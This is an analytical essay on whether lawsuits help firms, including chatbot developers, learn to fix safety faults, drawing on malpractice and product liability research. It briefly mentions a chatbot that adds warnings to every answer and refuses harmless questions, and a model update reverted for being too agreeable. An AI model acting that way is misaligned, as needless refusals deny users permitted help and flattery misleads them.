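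The calculation so far assumes that a claim arrives on the day of the injury. Malpractice insurers have good data on the actual delay. ECRI's *Average Duration of Malpractice Claims, Common Contributing Factors* (2013) describes a study of claims data for 40,916 American physicians, in which claims arrived an average of 22.8 months after the incident and took another 20.3 months to resolve. Cohen and Hughes found similar delays in state records. Injuries were reported to the insurer after 15 to 24 months on average, and the whole process took nearly four years in Florida, Texas and Missouri and slightly more than five in Nevada and Illinois.

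The available figures for product liability suits count only the time after filing. Above the Law's *The Trajectory Of Civil Cases In Federal Court* (2021) analyzed cases filed since 2000 and found that product liability injury suits lasted 787 days on average, longer than any other type. Those that settled averaged 1,119 days, or about three years. The overall average is lower, probably because it includes cases that judges dismissed early or sent back to state courts. The analysis excludes multidistrict litigation, in which one judge handles many related suits together.

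Few cases go to trial, and those that do typically take about two and a half years. *Tort Bench and Jury Trials in State Courts, 2005* (Cohen 2009) reports a median of 29 months from filing to verdict for product liability cases not involving asbestos. *Product Liability Litigation*, a study of 305 verdicts from 1983 to 1985 by the US government's audit office (GAO), gives an average of two and a half years from filing to trial. Appeals added ten months, and the slowest case took 9.7 years to reach a verdict. The similar figures two decades apart suggest that a temporary backlog did not cause these delays.

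If an injured chatbot user waited as long as a malpractice claimant before suing, and the suit then took as long to settle as a typical product liability suit, the developer would pay about five years after the injury. It would learn what happened from the complaint, almost two years after the injury. Claims over chatbots may come sooner than malpractice claims, since a family can find the conversation on a phone and doesn't need to obtain hospital records.

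### How long models stay on sale

AI models don't last very long. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists retirement dates for the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Eleven versions of Claude with a date in their name were due to retire by the end of November 2026. Counting from that date, which is usually close to the release, they lasted 12 to 25 months, with a median of 14. Text models on OpenAI's current API shutdown list will have lasted roughly 12 to 30 months. GPT-5, for example, dates from August 2025 and shuts down on 11 December 2026.

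Models in consumer chatbots, where someone like Martin would meet them, can be retired even faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026) and removed it from ChatGPT less than six months later, on 14 October (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*). Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, arrived in July and is due to leave ChatGPT on 23 December. Most users may stop using a model well before it is retired. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, only 0.1% of users still chose that model each day.

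A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI updated the style of GPT-5.5 Instant five weeks after launching GPT-5.5. In April 2025, it reverted an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too agreeable. A claim about GPT-4o's behavior that week would concern a version that existed only briefly.

If claims took as long to arrive as malpractice claims do, the average claim would arrive after the median Claude model had left the API, and more than a year after GPT-5.5 had left ChatGPT. A firm that counted claims for nine years would go through seven or eight models if each lasted 14 months. The count would reflect the fix, everything else that changed between models, and growth in the number of users. If the number of conversations doubled while the fix halved the risk per conversation, the number of claims would stay the same.

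The delay between injuries and claims also slows down the firm with 200 claims a year. It is the main obstacle for a large firm like this, whereas a small firm is limited mainly by how few claims it gets. The large firm needs only 33 days' worth of injuries to see the difference, but the claims from those injuries will arrive over several years. Meanwhile, it keeps receiving claims for injuries from before the fix, which it has to set aside by checking the date of each injury. It could save some time by comparing only the claims that arrive early, if it knew what share of claims normally do.

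### What a single transcript can show

A single claim against a chatbot developer can teach it more than the counts above suggest, because the claim may come with a transcript. If Martin's family attaches the conversation to its complaint, an engineer can read the question and the answer and see that the answer is dangerous. The engineer doesn't need statistics, because one example is enough to disprove the statement "our model never tells people to double a blood thinner".

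The engineer can then put Martin's question to the current model, which makes the delay matter much less. The transcript remains useful after the old model has gone, because it works as a test for every later one. It may even be possible to rerun the old model, since Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term. (The weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves.)

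A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so an engineer trying to reproduce bad advice has to ask more than once. If the advice appears in one reply out of 500, then 500 attempts will miss it 37% of the time, and it takes about 1,500 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. A computer can easily run that many. Failing to reproduce the advice after a handful of tries is very weak evidence that the chatbot never gives it.

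A developer cannot tell from one case how common the problem is. If it receives one claim in a year, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from one claim in 40 years to between five and six a year. A developer deciding whether to spend $6 million on retraining needs a much more precise estimate. Searching its logs, as in Martin's case, can partly help. The search measures how often the chatbot gives the advice, but not how many people follow it and get hurt.

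The same limit applies to checking a fix. The engineer can rerun the question to see whether the model still gives the bad answer to Martin's wording and to variations on it. A patch could pass that test and still fail with users who describe the problem differently, or make the model so cautious that people turn to a worse source. To know whether injuries have fallen, the developer has to count injuries or warning events that track them closely.

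A developer with few claims can therefore learn more from the content of the complaints than from their number, and it can get most of the quantitative data it needs from its own logs and tests.

But some faults don't show up in any single transcript. Suppose a chatbot tells people with mild chest pain to rest and see a doctor in the morning. That is reasonable advice for many of them, and an expert reading any one conversation might defend it. The fault could be that the chatbot gives this advice to 3% of the people who are having a heart attack, whereas a good nurse would give it to 1%. To detect this, the developer would have to find out what happened to many users afterwards, and most of them will never tell it.

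## Studies of what happened when liability law changed

Most of the good evidence on whether liability makes people safer comes from medicine, because hospitals record what happens to millions of patients. Studies of manufacturers are fewer and rougher, and chatbot developers rarely find out what happens to their users. Since the 1970s, American states have repeatedly changed how much injured patients can collect and how courts judge a doctor's care, and researchers have compared patients' outcomes before and after these changes.

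### Comparing places where the law changed

Economists call the usual design *difference-in-differences*. Suppose that one state introduces a limit on damages and its neighbor does not (the figures are invented). The share of heart attack patients who die in hospital falls from 10% to 9% in the first state and from 11% to 9.5% in the second. The first state improved by half a percentage point less, so the estimate is that the limit raised its death rate by half a point, even though the rate fell there. This estimate is right only if the two states would otherwise have improved at the same pace. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the two death rates moved together before the change.

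These studies most often examine caps on *noneconomic damages*, which are payments for pain and suffering. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2015) reports that these payments make up more than half of a typical malpractice award and that nearly thirty states cap them. A cap reduces the damages a defendant might owe without changing the content of the complaint, so it is a fairly direct test of whether the amount of damages matters.

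The test has a weakness. Most doctors have insurance, and their premiums usually don't depend on their own claims, so a cap on damages hardly changes what they pay. A cap matters to doctors mainly if it makes a lawsuit less likely, since insurance doesn't cover a damaged reputation. Researchers disagree about whether caps make lawsuits less likely. Frakes and Jena cite one estimate that claims fall by 29% after a cap, but other estimates vary widely.

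The design also measures only the effect of somewhat more or less liability. Patients can still sue in a state that caps damages, so even if caps have no effect, abolishing malpractice law might have one.

A bigger gap is that these studies don't measure what firms learn. Hospital records show whether a patient died, but not whether a complaint led staff to rewrite a checklist. If hospitals learned a great deal from complaints both in states with caps and in states without them, comparing the states would not reveal it. Nor would it reveal a lesson that one hospital learned from a lawsuit and published, and that hospitals everywhere then adopted. The studies can therefore show that larger payments did little without ruling out that hospitals learned from lawsuits.

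### Thirty-seven studies of malpractice liability

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes, Blumenkranz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies published between 1990 and 2019, some of which measured several outcomes.

| Outcome | Studies | Found no association with liability | Found some evidence of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births (such as newborns' health scores and birth injuries) | 16 | 9 | 7 |
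| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures (such as patient safety and satisfaction) | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Most of the evidence in the last column is limited or appears in only some of a study's analyses. A study that is too small can miss a real effect, and these studies differed too much for Mello and colleagues to pool them into one estimate. Still, 38 of these 55 results show no sign that liability pressure improved care, which would be surprising if it improved care greatly.

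In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review, Sage and Underhill found the review's answer convincing but raised several problems with the underlying research. One is that careless treatment leads to claims, so places with more claims might have worse care even if the threat of a lawsuit makes every doctor more careful. The two effects could offset each other in the data. This problem could affect the 21 of 37 studies whose measure of liability included the number of claims, their cost, or the price of insurance. Studies of changes in the law mostly avoid it.

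Another problem with these studies is that doctors often don't know the law. Sage and Underhill write that doctors form their views of liability from rumors, anecdotes, premium trends and political campaigns. A cap on damages can't change the behavior of a doctor who has never heard of it. Ignorance of the law should matter less for a large AI developer, which employs lawyers to follow changes in the law.

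Sage and Underhill also mention that discovery can reveal why someone was injured. The review mostly covers deaths, complications and hospital admissions, so it would show this benefit only if discovery had already made patients safer in one place than in another.

### Injuries without claims and claims without errors

The threat of lawsuits gives doctors a reason to take more care only if care protects them from being sued. Two large studies of hospital records suggest that negligence and lawsuits are only weakly related. *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence in New York filed a claim. *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert et al., 2000) found that 97% of negligently injured patients in those states did not sue. Of the 18 patients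 in its sample who filed claims, 14 had received care in which the reviewers found no negligence.

Coverage was therefore terrible and the accuracy of claims was not much better, but payments were a good deal more accurate. *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert et al., 2006) reports doctors' reviews of 1,452 closed claims from five insurers. About 37% of the claims involved no error. Patients received money in 73% of the claims that involved an injury from an error and in 28% of those that involved an injury without one. About four in five payments went to patients whom an error had injured. A hospital could therefore identify its mistakes more reliably from paid claims than from all claims, but it would have to wait years for the payments.

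Claims also give a distorted picture of which errors are common. *Surgical never events* are mistakes that should never happen, such as leaving a sponge inside a patient. *National Practitioner Data Bank malpractice payment reports related to surgical never events* (2026) explains that these cases are probably overrepresented among paid claims because the records often make the mistake obvious and the patient's lawyer may need little expert help. Chatbot developers should likewise expect more claims from failures that are obvious in a transcript than from equally harmful ones that aren't, such as chest pain advice that looks reasonable in any single conversation.

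People sometimes sue because of delays, unavoidable complications, unrealistic hopes or poor communication rather than errors, according to *Malpractice Claims and Incident Reporting* (2022), which found that adverse events explain only a minority of claims. But a claim can also expose an event that staff were too ashamed to report.

### Raising the standard instead of the payment

Frakes and Jena suspected that researchers who study caps on damages are examining the wrong part of liability law. In an earlier version of their paper (Frakes and Jena 2014), they complained that researchers discuss liability pressure without asking "pressure to do what?" American courts have generally judged doctors by what other doctors customarily do, so a doctor who follows custom is not negligent. A larger penalty gives that doctor no reason to do better than custom.

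In their model, patients differ in the severity of their disease, *s*, from 0 to 1. A precaution costs the doctor *C*, and its benefit to the patient, *B*(*s*), grows with severity. Doctors underestimate this benefit as *B*\*(*s*). Suppose, using invented numbers, that *C* is $100, *B*(*s*) is $1,000 × *s*, and *B*\*(*s*) is $500 × *s*. The precaution is then worth taking for every patient with severity above 0.1, but doctors take it only for those above 0.2.

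The precaution is worth $150 to a patient at 0.15, but the doctor thinks it is worth $75 and so sees a net loss of $25 in taking it.

- If the court follows custom, it draws the line at 0.2. The doctor skips the precaution and owes nothing. A cap makes no difference because there are no damages to cap.
- If the court draws the line at 0.1, a doctor who skips the precaution owes the patient $150, so the doctor takes it. A cap that halved the damages would still make no difference, because $75 is more than $25.

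In this model, liability under a customary standard improves care only when doctors fear that a court will misjudge the custom. This uncertainty, which Calfee and Craswell studied, gives doctors a vague reason to do more but no guidance on what to do.

To test this, Frakes and Jena studied changes in how states define custom. Many states used to compare doctors with others in the same locality, but about 16 of them switched to a national standard during the study period. Because medical care varied a lot between regions, the switch raised the legal standard in states where care had been poor and arguably lowered it where care had been good. Frakes and Jena used hospital records from 1977 to 2005 to compare both groups with other states, and separately estimated the effect of damage caps. Negative numbers in the table are improvements.

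| Outcome | Standard raised | Standard lowered | Damages capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital from selected conditions | −7.6% | +5.2% | +0.8% |
| Avoidable hospitalizations | −54.5% | −1.1% | −0.5% |
| Serious tearing during childbirth | −39.6% | +5.0% | −7.8% |
| Preventable delivery complications | −40.3% | +11% | −4.9% |

Caps on damages had little or no effect. After controlling for other laws, patient characteristics and each state's own trend, Frakes and Jena found the data consistent with caps raising hospital deaths by at most 2.1% and delivery complications by at most 5.7%. They also found changes very close to zero in six kinds of cancer screening, such as mammograms. Missed cancers are a common reason for malpractice suits, so screening is one place where doctors should respond to liability if they respond at all.

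Raising the standard, by contrast, seems to have greatly improved care. For childbirth injuries, it closed about half of the initial gap between the worse states and the national average. Lowering the standard harmed care much less than raising it improved care, and most estimates of the harm were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Frakes and Jena suggest that doctors who have learned a better practice keep it even when the law no longer requires it.

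The direction of these effects is more believable than their size. Frakes and Jena read changes in logarithms directly as percentages, which exaggerates large falls. The reported 54.5% fall is really about 42%, and the two near 40% are really about 33%. When they allowed each state its own trend, the estimates for deaths and childbirth injuries were no longer statistically significant, though the other two still were. Only some of the 16 states started out below average on any given measure. States with unusually bad results also tend to improve without a change in the law. Frakes and Jena checked for this and found that the improvement began when the law changed, not earlier, which is reassuring. But a two-fifths fall in avoidable hospitalizations is a lot to expect from a rule about which doctors a court compares a defendant with.

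If the direction of the effect is right, a rule's content can matter more than the amount of money behind it. The switch changed what doctors had to do to avoid paying damages, but did not raise the damages. Doctors may have responded out of fear of liability, or because they learned from it that colleagues elsewhere did things differently and better. Frakes and Jena mention both explanations, and their data can't separate them. If doctors mainly needed the information, a published guideline might have worked as well as a legal standard.

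AI developers could be in a similar position if courts judge them by what other developers customarily do. Larger awards would then mostly reinforce existing practice, which is also Weil's objection to negligence. A court could do better where one developer has already solved a problem, for example by having its chatbot send people with questions about missed doses to a pharmacist. But doctors in the weaker states could copy better practices from elsewhere, while AI developers have none to copy for problems that no developer has solved.

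### Evidence that caps made patients less safe

Some studies of caps conflict with Frakes and Jena's findings. Zabinski and Black (2012) examined the cap that Texas adopted in 2003, using a wide range of *patient safety indicators*, which count complications that hospitals can often prevent, and found that these complications became more common after the cap. Frakes and Jena replied that an estimate based on a single state should be treated with caution, since anything else that happened in Texas at the time could explain it. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black 2022) extended the work to five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2006. It again found that preventable complications became more common, increasing gradually over several years.

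Two studies of childbirth had partly similar results. Currie and MacLeod (2008) found that caps on noneconomic damages increased preventable complications. Iizuka (2013) found an increase after other reforms, including caps on punitive damages, but not after caps on noneconomic damages. This is odd, because those caps probably reduce liability the most of these reforms. In the review by Mello and colleagues, two of the six studies of safety indicators or complications after surgery found an association with liability.

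The results may differ because the studies measure different things. Preventing infections and falls depends on a hospital's routines, and some hospitals pay their own claims, so a cap changes their bill more than an insured doctor's. The gradual increase that Zabinski and Black found would fit a hospital that slowly spends less on safety. If this is right, payments matter to organizations that bear them, and an AI developer is more like a hospital than an individual doctor.

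A study of military hospitals comes closer to showing what happens without liability. For decades, American service members treated in military hospitals could not sue for malpractice, but their spouses and children in the same hospitals could, as could service members treated in civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared these groups and also studied what happened when military hospitals closed and patients moved to civilian care. They estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

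The extra 5% is evidence of *defensive medicine*, meaning tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Liability apparently made doctors do more in general, with little benefit to patients. The AI counterpart might be a chatbot that adds a warning to every answer and refuses harmless questions. The study doesn't show how doctors would act without any liability, because the same doctors treated both groups and may have kept the same habits with each. Military doctors also don't pay damages personally, because patients who can sue must sue the government.

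### Liability costs, accidental deaths and research spending

Comparing states is less useful for manufactured products than for medicine, because a doctor usually practices in one state while a car company sells the same car in all of them. A cap on damages in Ohio hardly affects how the company designs brakes. The same is true of a developer that offers one chatbot nationwide. Researchers have therefore mostly compared industries or followed one industry over time, which makes it harder to separate the effect of liability from everything else that differed or changed.

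Rubin and Shepherd compared states in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007). Viscusi's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012) reports their main finding that caps on noneconomic damages and product liability reforms were among the measures associated with fewer accidental deaths, excluding those involving motor vehicles. Rubin and Shepherd estimated that there were 24,000 fewer deaths in total between 1981 and 2000. They argue that liability raises the price of products and services that keep people safe, such as medical care, so people buy less of them. Nelson and Drews (2008) similarly concluded that strict liability made new small aircraft more expensive and left people flying older, more dangerous ones.

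The mechanism is plausible, but the number of accidental deaths is a poor measure of product safety. These deaths include falls, drownings and poisonings, and few involve a defective product. A manufacturer could therefore make its products much safer after a lawsuit without noticeably changing the total. The result is stronger evidence that liability has side effects than that it fails to improve products.

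Viscusi and Michael Moore compared firms' liability costs with their spending on research and new products. Up to a point, higher liability costs went along with more research, but at very high levels firms spent less. Viscusi interprets this to mean that moderate liability encourages companies to develop safer products, while extreme liability encourages them to withdraw products or never launch them. He acknowledges that cause and effect are hard to separate. The figures also don't show what the research was for, so more of it may not have made products safer.

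Medical implants are a clearer case of liability driving firms away. In the early 1990s, patients with failed jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic, after the implant maker went bankrupt. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling materials to many makers of permanent implants. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that patents on implants fell by about a third compared with other medical devices. The suppliers faced large potential costs but had little reason to improve the plastic, since they could avoid the risk by leaving a market that earned them very little. Ball has a similar worry about AI, that victims will sue whichever company in the supply chain has the most money. A model developer in that position might refuse to serve hospitals rather than improve its medical answers.

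Viscusi also compared states that allow punitive damages with states that don't, and found no sign that punitive damages made anyone safer. His measures included toxic chemical accidents, accidental deaths and insurance premiums. This finding counts against Weil's proposal but doesn't rule it out, because most punitive awards have followed no formula, whereas Weil wants courts to tie them to a specific estimate of risk.

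Having such an estimate can hurt a company in court. In a case over minivan door latches, Chrysler had calculated that a new design would cost $100,000 for retooling plus 50 cents per vehicle, and had decided it was not worth it. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. Viscusi describes an experiment in which mock jurors punished a company for weighing costs against benefits, even though it had used the federal car safety regulator's method. Economists would want an AI developer to make this kind of calculation before deciding which faults to fix. If juries punish companies for the calculation, lawyers will advise against writing it down, and the company will know less about its product.

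### What verdicts did to carmakers

If investors or customers learn something new about a car from a verdict, its maker should lose more than the damages it pays. Garber and Adams (1998) tested this in *Product and Stock Market Responses to Automotive Product Liability Verdicts*, using verdicts from 1985 to 1996 in injury cases.

One study looked at 61 verdicts against carmakers and compared the sales of the car model involved in the month after each verdict with a forecast. Sales were about 2% lower than forecast by the study's more accurate method. But monthly sales vary so much that the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, so the true effect could be zero or a fall of up to 8%.

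The study also looked at share prices over the two trading days after 64 verdicts against American manufacturers and 116 in their favor. Prices rose very slightly after defeats and fell very slightly after victories, the opposite of what one would expect, but both changes were small enough to be chance. Prices seemed to fall as expected only after a few awards above $50 million.

This test could not have detected a loss as small as the average award, which was $13.4 million. After losing, a company's value rose by an estimated $25 million, with a margin of error of roughly $137 million, so a loss of $110 million, eight times the average award, would still be consistent with the data. Garber and Adams also point out that companies may settle the cases most likely to alarm the public, and that many small costs can add up. Investors may also react earlier. In a study of 29 product lawsuits,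 Viscusi and Joni Hersch found that share prices fell when newspapers reported that a suit was pending.

The study is still evidence against the idea that each verdict causes a public reaction that forces a company to act. In a related study, Garber found that newspapers almost never covered car trials before the verdict and almost never reported verdicts that cleared the manufacturer, so customers had little chance to react to either.

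Garber and Adams think companies respond mainly to rare, extreme liability cases, which executives remember and try hard to avoid. They compare product liability to a "lawn rake" that affects many kinds of behavior at once, when a scalpel would be better. They also quote a Chrysler vice president who said engineers feared, among other things, that improving a design quickly could look like admitting the old one was defective. The new EU directive's rule on updates partly addresses that fear.

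### Whether widely sold products need product liability

Polinsky and Shavell drew a radical conclusion from evidence like this. Shavell had done much to develop the economic model of accidents. In Polinsky and Shavell's *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), the two economists argued that for many widely sold products, society might be better off without product liability. Their argument is about what liability adds:

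1. Companies lose customers when their products hurt people, and the press has good reason to report on dangers in a popular product.
2. Regulators already set safety rules for cars, medicines, aircraft and many household goods.
3. Liability therefore improves safety only where markets and regulators have both missed something.
4. The liability system is expensive to run, and insurance already covers part of many victims' losses.

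They supported the third step with studies of three industries. Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but the fatal accident rate fell more slowly over that period than it had in earlier decades. John Graham found no detectable effect of liability on motor vehicle deaths between 1950 and 1988. Lawsuits against makers of the vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987, while the vaccine stayed essentially the same.

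These comparisons over time are weaker than the medical studies because there is no similar industry without the rise in lawsuits to compare against. Small aircraft might have become more dangerous for some unrelated reason, and liability might have prevented an even worse result. The vaccine example is more informative because it concerns the product itself rather than a national accident rate. It shows that a product can stay the same despite a hundredfold increase in lawsuits, but not whether the manufacturers had a safer vaccine available.

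Graham also studied five specific safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank and rollovers in a Jeep. Liability wasn't necessary for the improvement in any of them, because regulators or worries about reputation would eventually have led to it. But Graham thought lawsuits might have sped up some improvements, partly through publicity. When a product stays in use for years, an earlier fix could prevent many injuries.

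Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, replied that the evidence was far too thin to justify giving up a body of law. Polinsky and Shavell had started from a lack of proof that liability makes products safer, and Goldberg and Zipursky doubted that any area of law could pass such a test. They also noted that the argument applies to ordinary negligence as well as strict liability, so a careless manufacturer would owe its injured customers nothing. They accused Polinsky and Shavell of trusting markets and regulators too much, and of leaving out the principle that someone wrongfully injured should be able to hold the manufacturer to account. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, stood by their position.

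Goldberg and Zipursky are right that studies this crude can't establish that liability does nothing. Accountability is a good reason to keep product liability even if it doesn't make products safer, but it doesn't help decide whether companies learn what to fix from lawsuits. Polinsky and Shavell's argument is useful for that narrower question because it draws attention to what a company would have learned anyway from customers, journalists and regulators.

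Their conclusion does not carry over easily to AI. Chatbots are very widely sold and the press readily covers their failures, but no regulator tests a chatbot's medical advice before release, whereas the Food and Drug Administration requires trials of a new medicine. Users also often can't tell that an answer was wrong. Because regulation is weaker and customers are less informed, liability can do more to improve safety. Polinsky and Shavell also exempt harm to strangers from their argument, because people who never bought the product can't punish the company by taking their business elsewhere. That exception would cover a person defrauded by someone else's AI agent, or a company in Hugging Face's position.

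## Interviews and surveys inside hospitals and manufacturers

Studies of outcomes can't show whether the people who could fix a problem ever read the complaint, so a few researchers have asked the people who handle lawsuits and design products. Hospital staff mostly said they learn useful things from lawsuits, while people in manufacturing mostly complained that they learn very little.

### A survey of hospital risk managers

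The most detailed study is law professor Joanna Schwartz's *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013). It focuses on *risk managers*, whom American hospitals began hiring in the 1970s to buy insurance and handle legal claims. Schwartz first interviewed 25 people, starting with contacts at her own university's hospital and asking them to suggest others. A national association of risk managers then emailed her survey to its 5,251 members in the spring of 2012. She received 413 usable replies, about 8%, and chose ten respondents to interview from kinds of hospital she had mostly missed in the first round.

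In a survey that asked about four sources of information, fewer than 5% of respondents said their hospital rarely or never used lawsuits to improve safety.

| Source | Hospital reviews it often or sometimes | Respondent finds it very or somewhat useful |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints and notices of claim | 86% | 73% |
| Trends across claims | 86% | 84% |
| Discovery material | 81% | 80% |
| Closed claims (files of finished cases) | 76% | 73% |

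Respondents rated their hospital's own incident reports higher than any of these. This raises the question of what lawsuits add when a hospital already has an internal reporting system.

### What hospitals found in lawsuits

A hospital learns the most from a *complaint* that describes an injury it didn't know about. Fifty-eight percent of respondents said that more than one in ten claims did this. Only 35% said so in hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, perhaps because a risk manager in a small hospital hears about most mistakes anyway.

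The surprises were mostly missed diagnoses, late diagnoses and wrong treatments. Staff can only report a mistake that somebody notices. One interviewee described an X-ray that a hospital had misread as normal. The patient returned three years later with lung cancer, and nobody had known about the mistake until then. Schwartz also cites a study of records at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where errors in diagnosis and treatment made up almost 25% of malpractice claims but only 1.1% of staff incident reports.

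A chatbot developer that relied on a button for reporting bad answers would have the same blind spot. A user wrongly reassured about chest pain has no reason to press the button. Lawsuits come too late to show a developer whether a recent fix worked, but because they come late, they can reveal harm that takes years to appear.

Staff also fail to report mistakes they know about. In another hospital study that Schwartz describes, only 13% of patients who brought claims had an incident report on file. Senior doctors there had told new ones not to fill out the forms.

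*Trends across claims* helped hospitals decide where to look for problems. One hospital noticed several claims over pulmonary embolisms, blood clots that block an artery in the lungs. It changed its electronic records so that staff had to assess patients for clots, and the interviewee said that embolisms and claims both fell. Another hospital found a cluster of claims over prostate cancer. A committee investigated and found that the diagnoses were correct but patients weren't following up on them, so the hospital set up a system to make sure they got treatment.

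These hospitals had far too few claims to measure whether a fix had worked, but they needed only enough to justify asking questions in one department. Managers can still read too much into a cluster of claims. At one hospital, patients sued the same surgeon several times within a year. Risk managers interviewed the patients, concluded that the surgeon communicated badly, and sent him on a course. Nobody sued him in the next nine years. The course may well have helped, but after an unusually bad year a surgeon will probably face fewer lawsuits anyway.

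Seventy-two percent of respondents said that discovery often or sometimes produced new and useful safety information. This is surprising, because hospitals must already investigate serious unexpected injuries to keep their accreditation. But people questioned under oath sometimes said things they hadn't told the hospital. Risk managers learned that equipment had failed, that nurses weren't following a policy, or that an employee had known about a problem and kept quiet.

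Preparing a defense can also bring in outside experts. After a patient died of bleeding in childbirth, the hospital's own doctors reviewed the case and called the outcome unfortunate but not malpractice. When a lawsuit followed, the hospital's insurer consulted three or four outside experts, who all criticized the care. The insurer used their opinions to press for changes in obstetrics and stricter internal reviews.

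*Closed claims* combine the medical record, the internal investigation, the testimony and the experts' reports in one file. Several interviewees who had followed a case through discovery said they learned little more from the closed file. Hospitals used these files mainly for teaching. One risk manager built compulsory training around the exhibits from a trial, and another used an obstetric case to show staff what they should have looked for.

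Researchers learn the most from closed claims when they pool them, because a rare error may happen at any one hospital only once in many years. Anesthesiologists have the best-known project of this kind, and other researchers have used pooled files to study sponges left inside patients. A company linked to the insurer of Harvard's hospitals coded about 30% of the country's malpractice cases so its customers could compare themselves with similar hospitals.

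### What hospitals ignore in a lawsuit

Schwartz acknowledges several flaws in lawsuit data. Few negligently injured patients sue, and many claims involve no negligence. The size of an award depends more on how badly the patient was hurt than on how badly the doctor behaved. Lawsuits also tend to blame individuals and miss faults in how a hospital organizes its work. Some respondents added that claims arrive too late to be of much use.

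Most hospitals in the study seem to know this. Of the respondents who used lawsuits for safety work, 97% also used incident reports, patients' complaints to the hospital and reports to risk management. They gave little attention to who won or how much money was paid. One risk manager said the lessons of a case had "nothing to do with the money spent".

But money did affect whether anyone acted on the lessons. Interviewees said that the threat of damages got people's attention and gave them leverage to make big changes. These hospitals seem to learn what went wrong from the information signal and get the motivation to fix it from the cost signal. The two signals could play the same roles at an AI developer. An engineer doesn't need to know the size of the settlement to see what was wrong with the chatbot's advice to Martin, but might need it to get a budget for retraining.

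### Whether fear of lawsuits keeps staff quiet

Many doctors and safety experts have argued that lawsuits make hospitals more dangerous because staff hide their mistakes to avoid being blamed in court. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, made this argument in its influential 1999 report *To Err Is Human*. If this argument is right, then for each lesson hospitals learn from a lawsuit, they might miss several others because staff don't report their mistakes.

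Hospital staff leave most errors unreported, but fear of lawsuits doesn't seem to be the main reason. According to research that Schwartz cites, doctors report no more errors in specialties where patients rarely sue, or in places that keep the reports confidential. They report almost as little in New Zealand, which compensates injured patients without requiring proof of fault. The reasons doctors and nurses gave researchers for not reporting errors included fear of punishment at work, lack of time, and doubt that reporting would achieve anything.

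Hospital managers once encouraged silence. Interviewees remembered lawyers telling everyone not to talk to the patient, and several said this advice had reversed in the previous decade or so. By 2012, 81% of the respondents who answered the question said their hospital had a policy of apologizing for substandard care. The University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting errors and offering compensation in the early 2000s, and claims there fell from 136 in 1999 to 61 in 2006. There was no comparison group, but openness did not produce the surge in claims that some researchers had predicted.

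Fear of lawsuits still affects what hospitals discuss in detail and write down. A hospital in South Carolina did not let nurses review each other's mistakes, because a patient's lawyer could have obtained the results. Two other hospitals avoided detailed discussion of open cases until they qualified for protection under a federal law that keeps patient safety data out of court. Every state also protects doctors' reviews of each other's work. Hospitals seem to have become more open partly because the law let them keep their internal discussions confidential.

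These laws cover health care, so a chatbot developer probably couldn't use them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, predicts that developers and insurers will hide their findings, as some already do after computer break-ins. It suggests that governments make it easy to send anonymized reports to a shared database. Giving developers the same confidentiality as hospitals might also help, but it would make it harder for people like Martin to prove their cases.

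### What manufacturers said about designing safer products

Manufacturers gave a much less favorable account. For RAND's 1983 study *Designing Safer Products*, George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed product safety officials at nine manufacturers known as safety leaders. According to Siliciano's *Corporate Behavior and the Social Efficiency of Tort Law* (1987), the study's main finding was that tort law imposed significant risks on these companies but gave them only "an extremely vague signal" about how to reduce those risks. Eads and Reuter also concluded that nobody had the data to say whether changes in law and regulation had made consumer goods safer.

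Nine leading companies are a small and unusual sample. They had probably fixed the obvious problems already, so a general warning to be careful was of little use to them, though a company that did no safety testing could learn something from it. Leading AI developers test their models extensively, which makes them more like the companies in the study.

Two later studies add a little. *The Economic Consequences of Expanded Corporate Liability* (Reuter, 1988) combined interviews with existing research, but was mainly about productivity and international competitiveness. *Product Liability, Punitive Damages, Business Decisions and Economic Outcomes* (1998) reviewed the evidence and called product liability "haphazard as a deterrence mechanism", with effects that varied widely between industries.

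People from industry described the problem in more detail in the National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994), a book based on a 1993 symposium. In *Approaches to Product Liability Risk in the U.S. Automotive Industry*, the General Motors lawyer Babcock (1994) complains that juries say whether a company is liable but not why. Babcock imagines six lawsuits over a car with its fuel tank near the rear. Some plaintiffs argue that the tank belonged on the left side, some that it belonged on the right, and some that either side would have been fine. Each argument wins once and loses once, so an engineer can't work out from the verdicts where to put the tank.

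By contrast, federal safety standards for cars contained almost 400 pages of engineering requirements, which designers could read before starting work. Babcock says these standards affected car design far more than lawsuits did.

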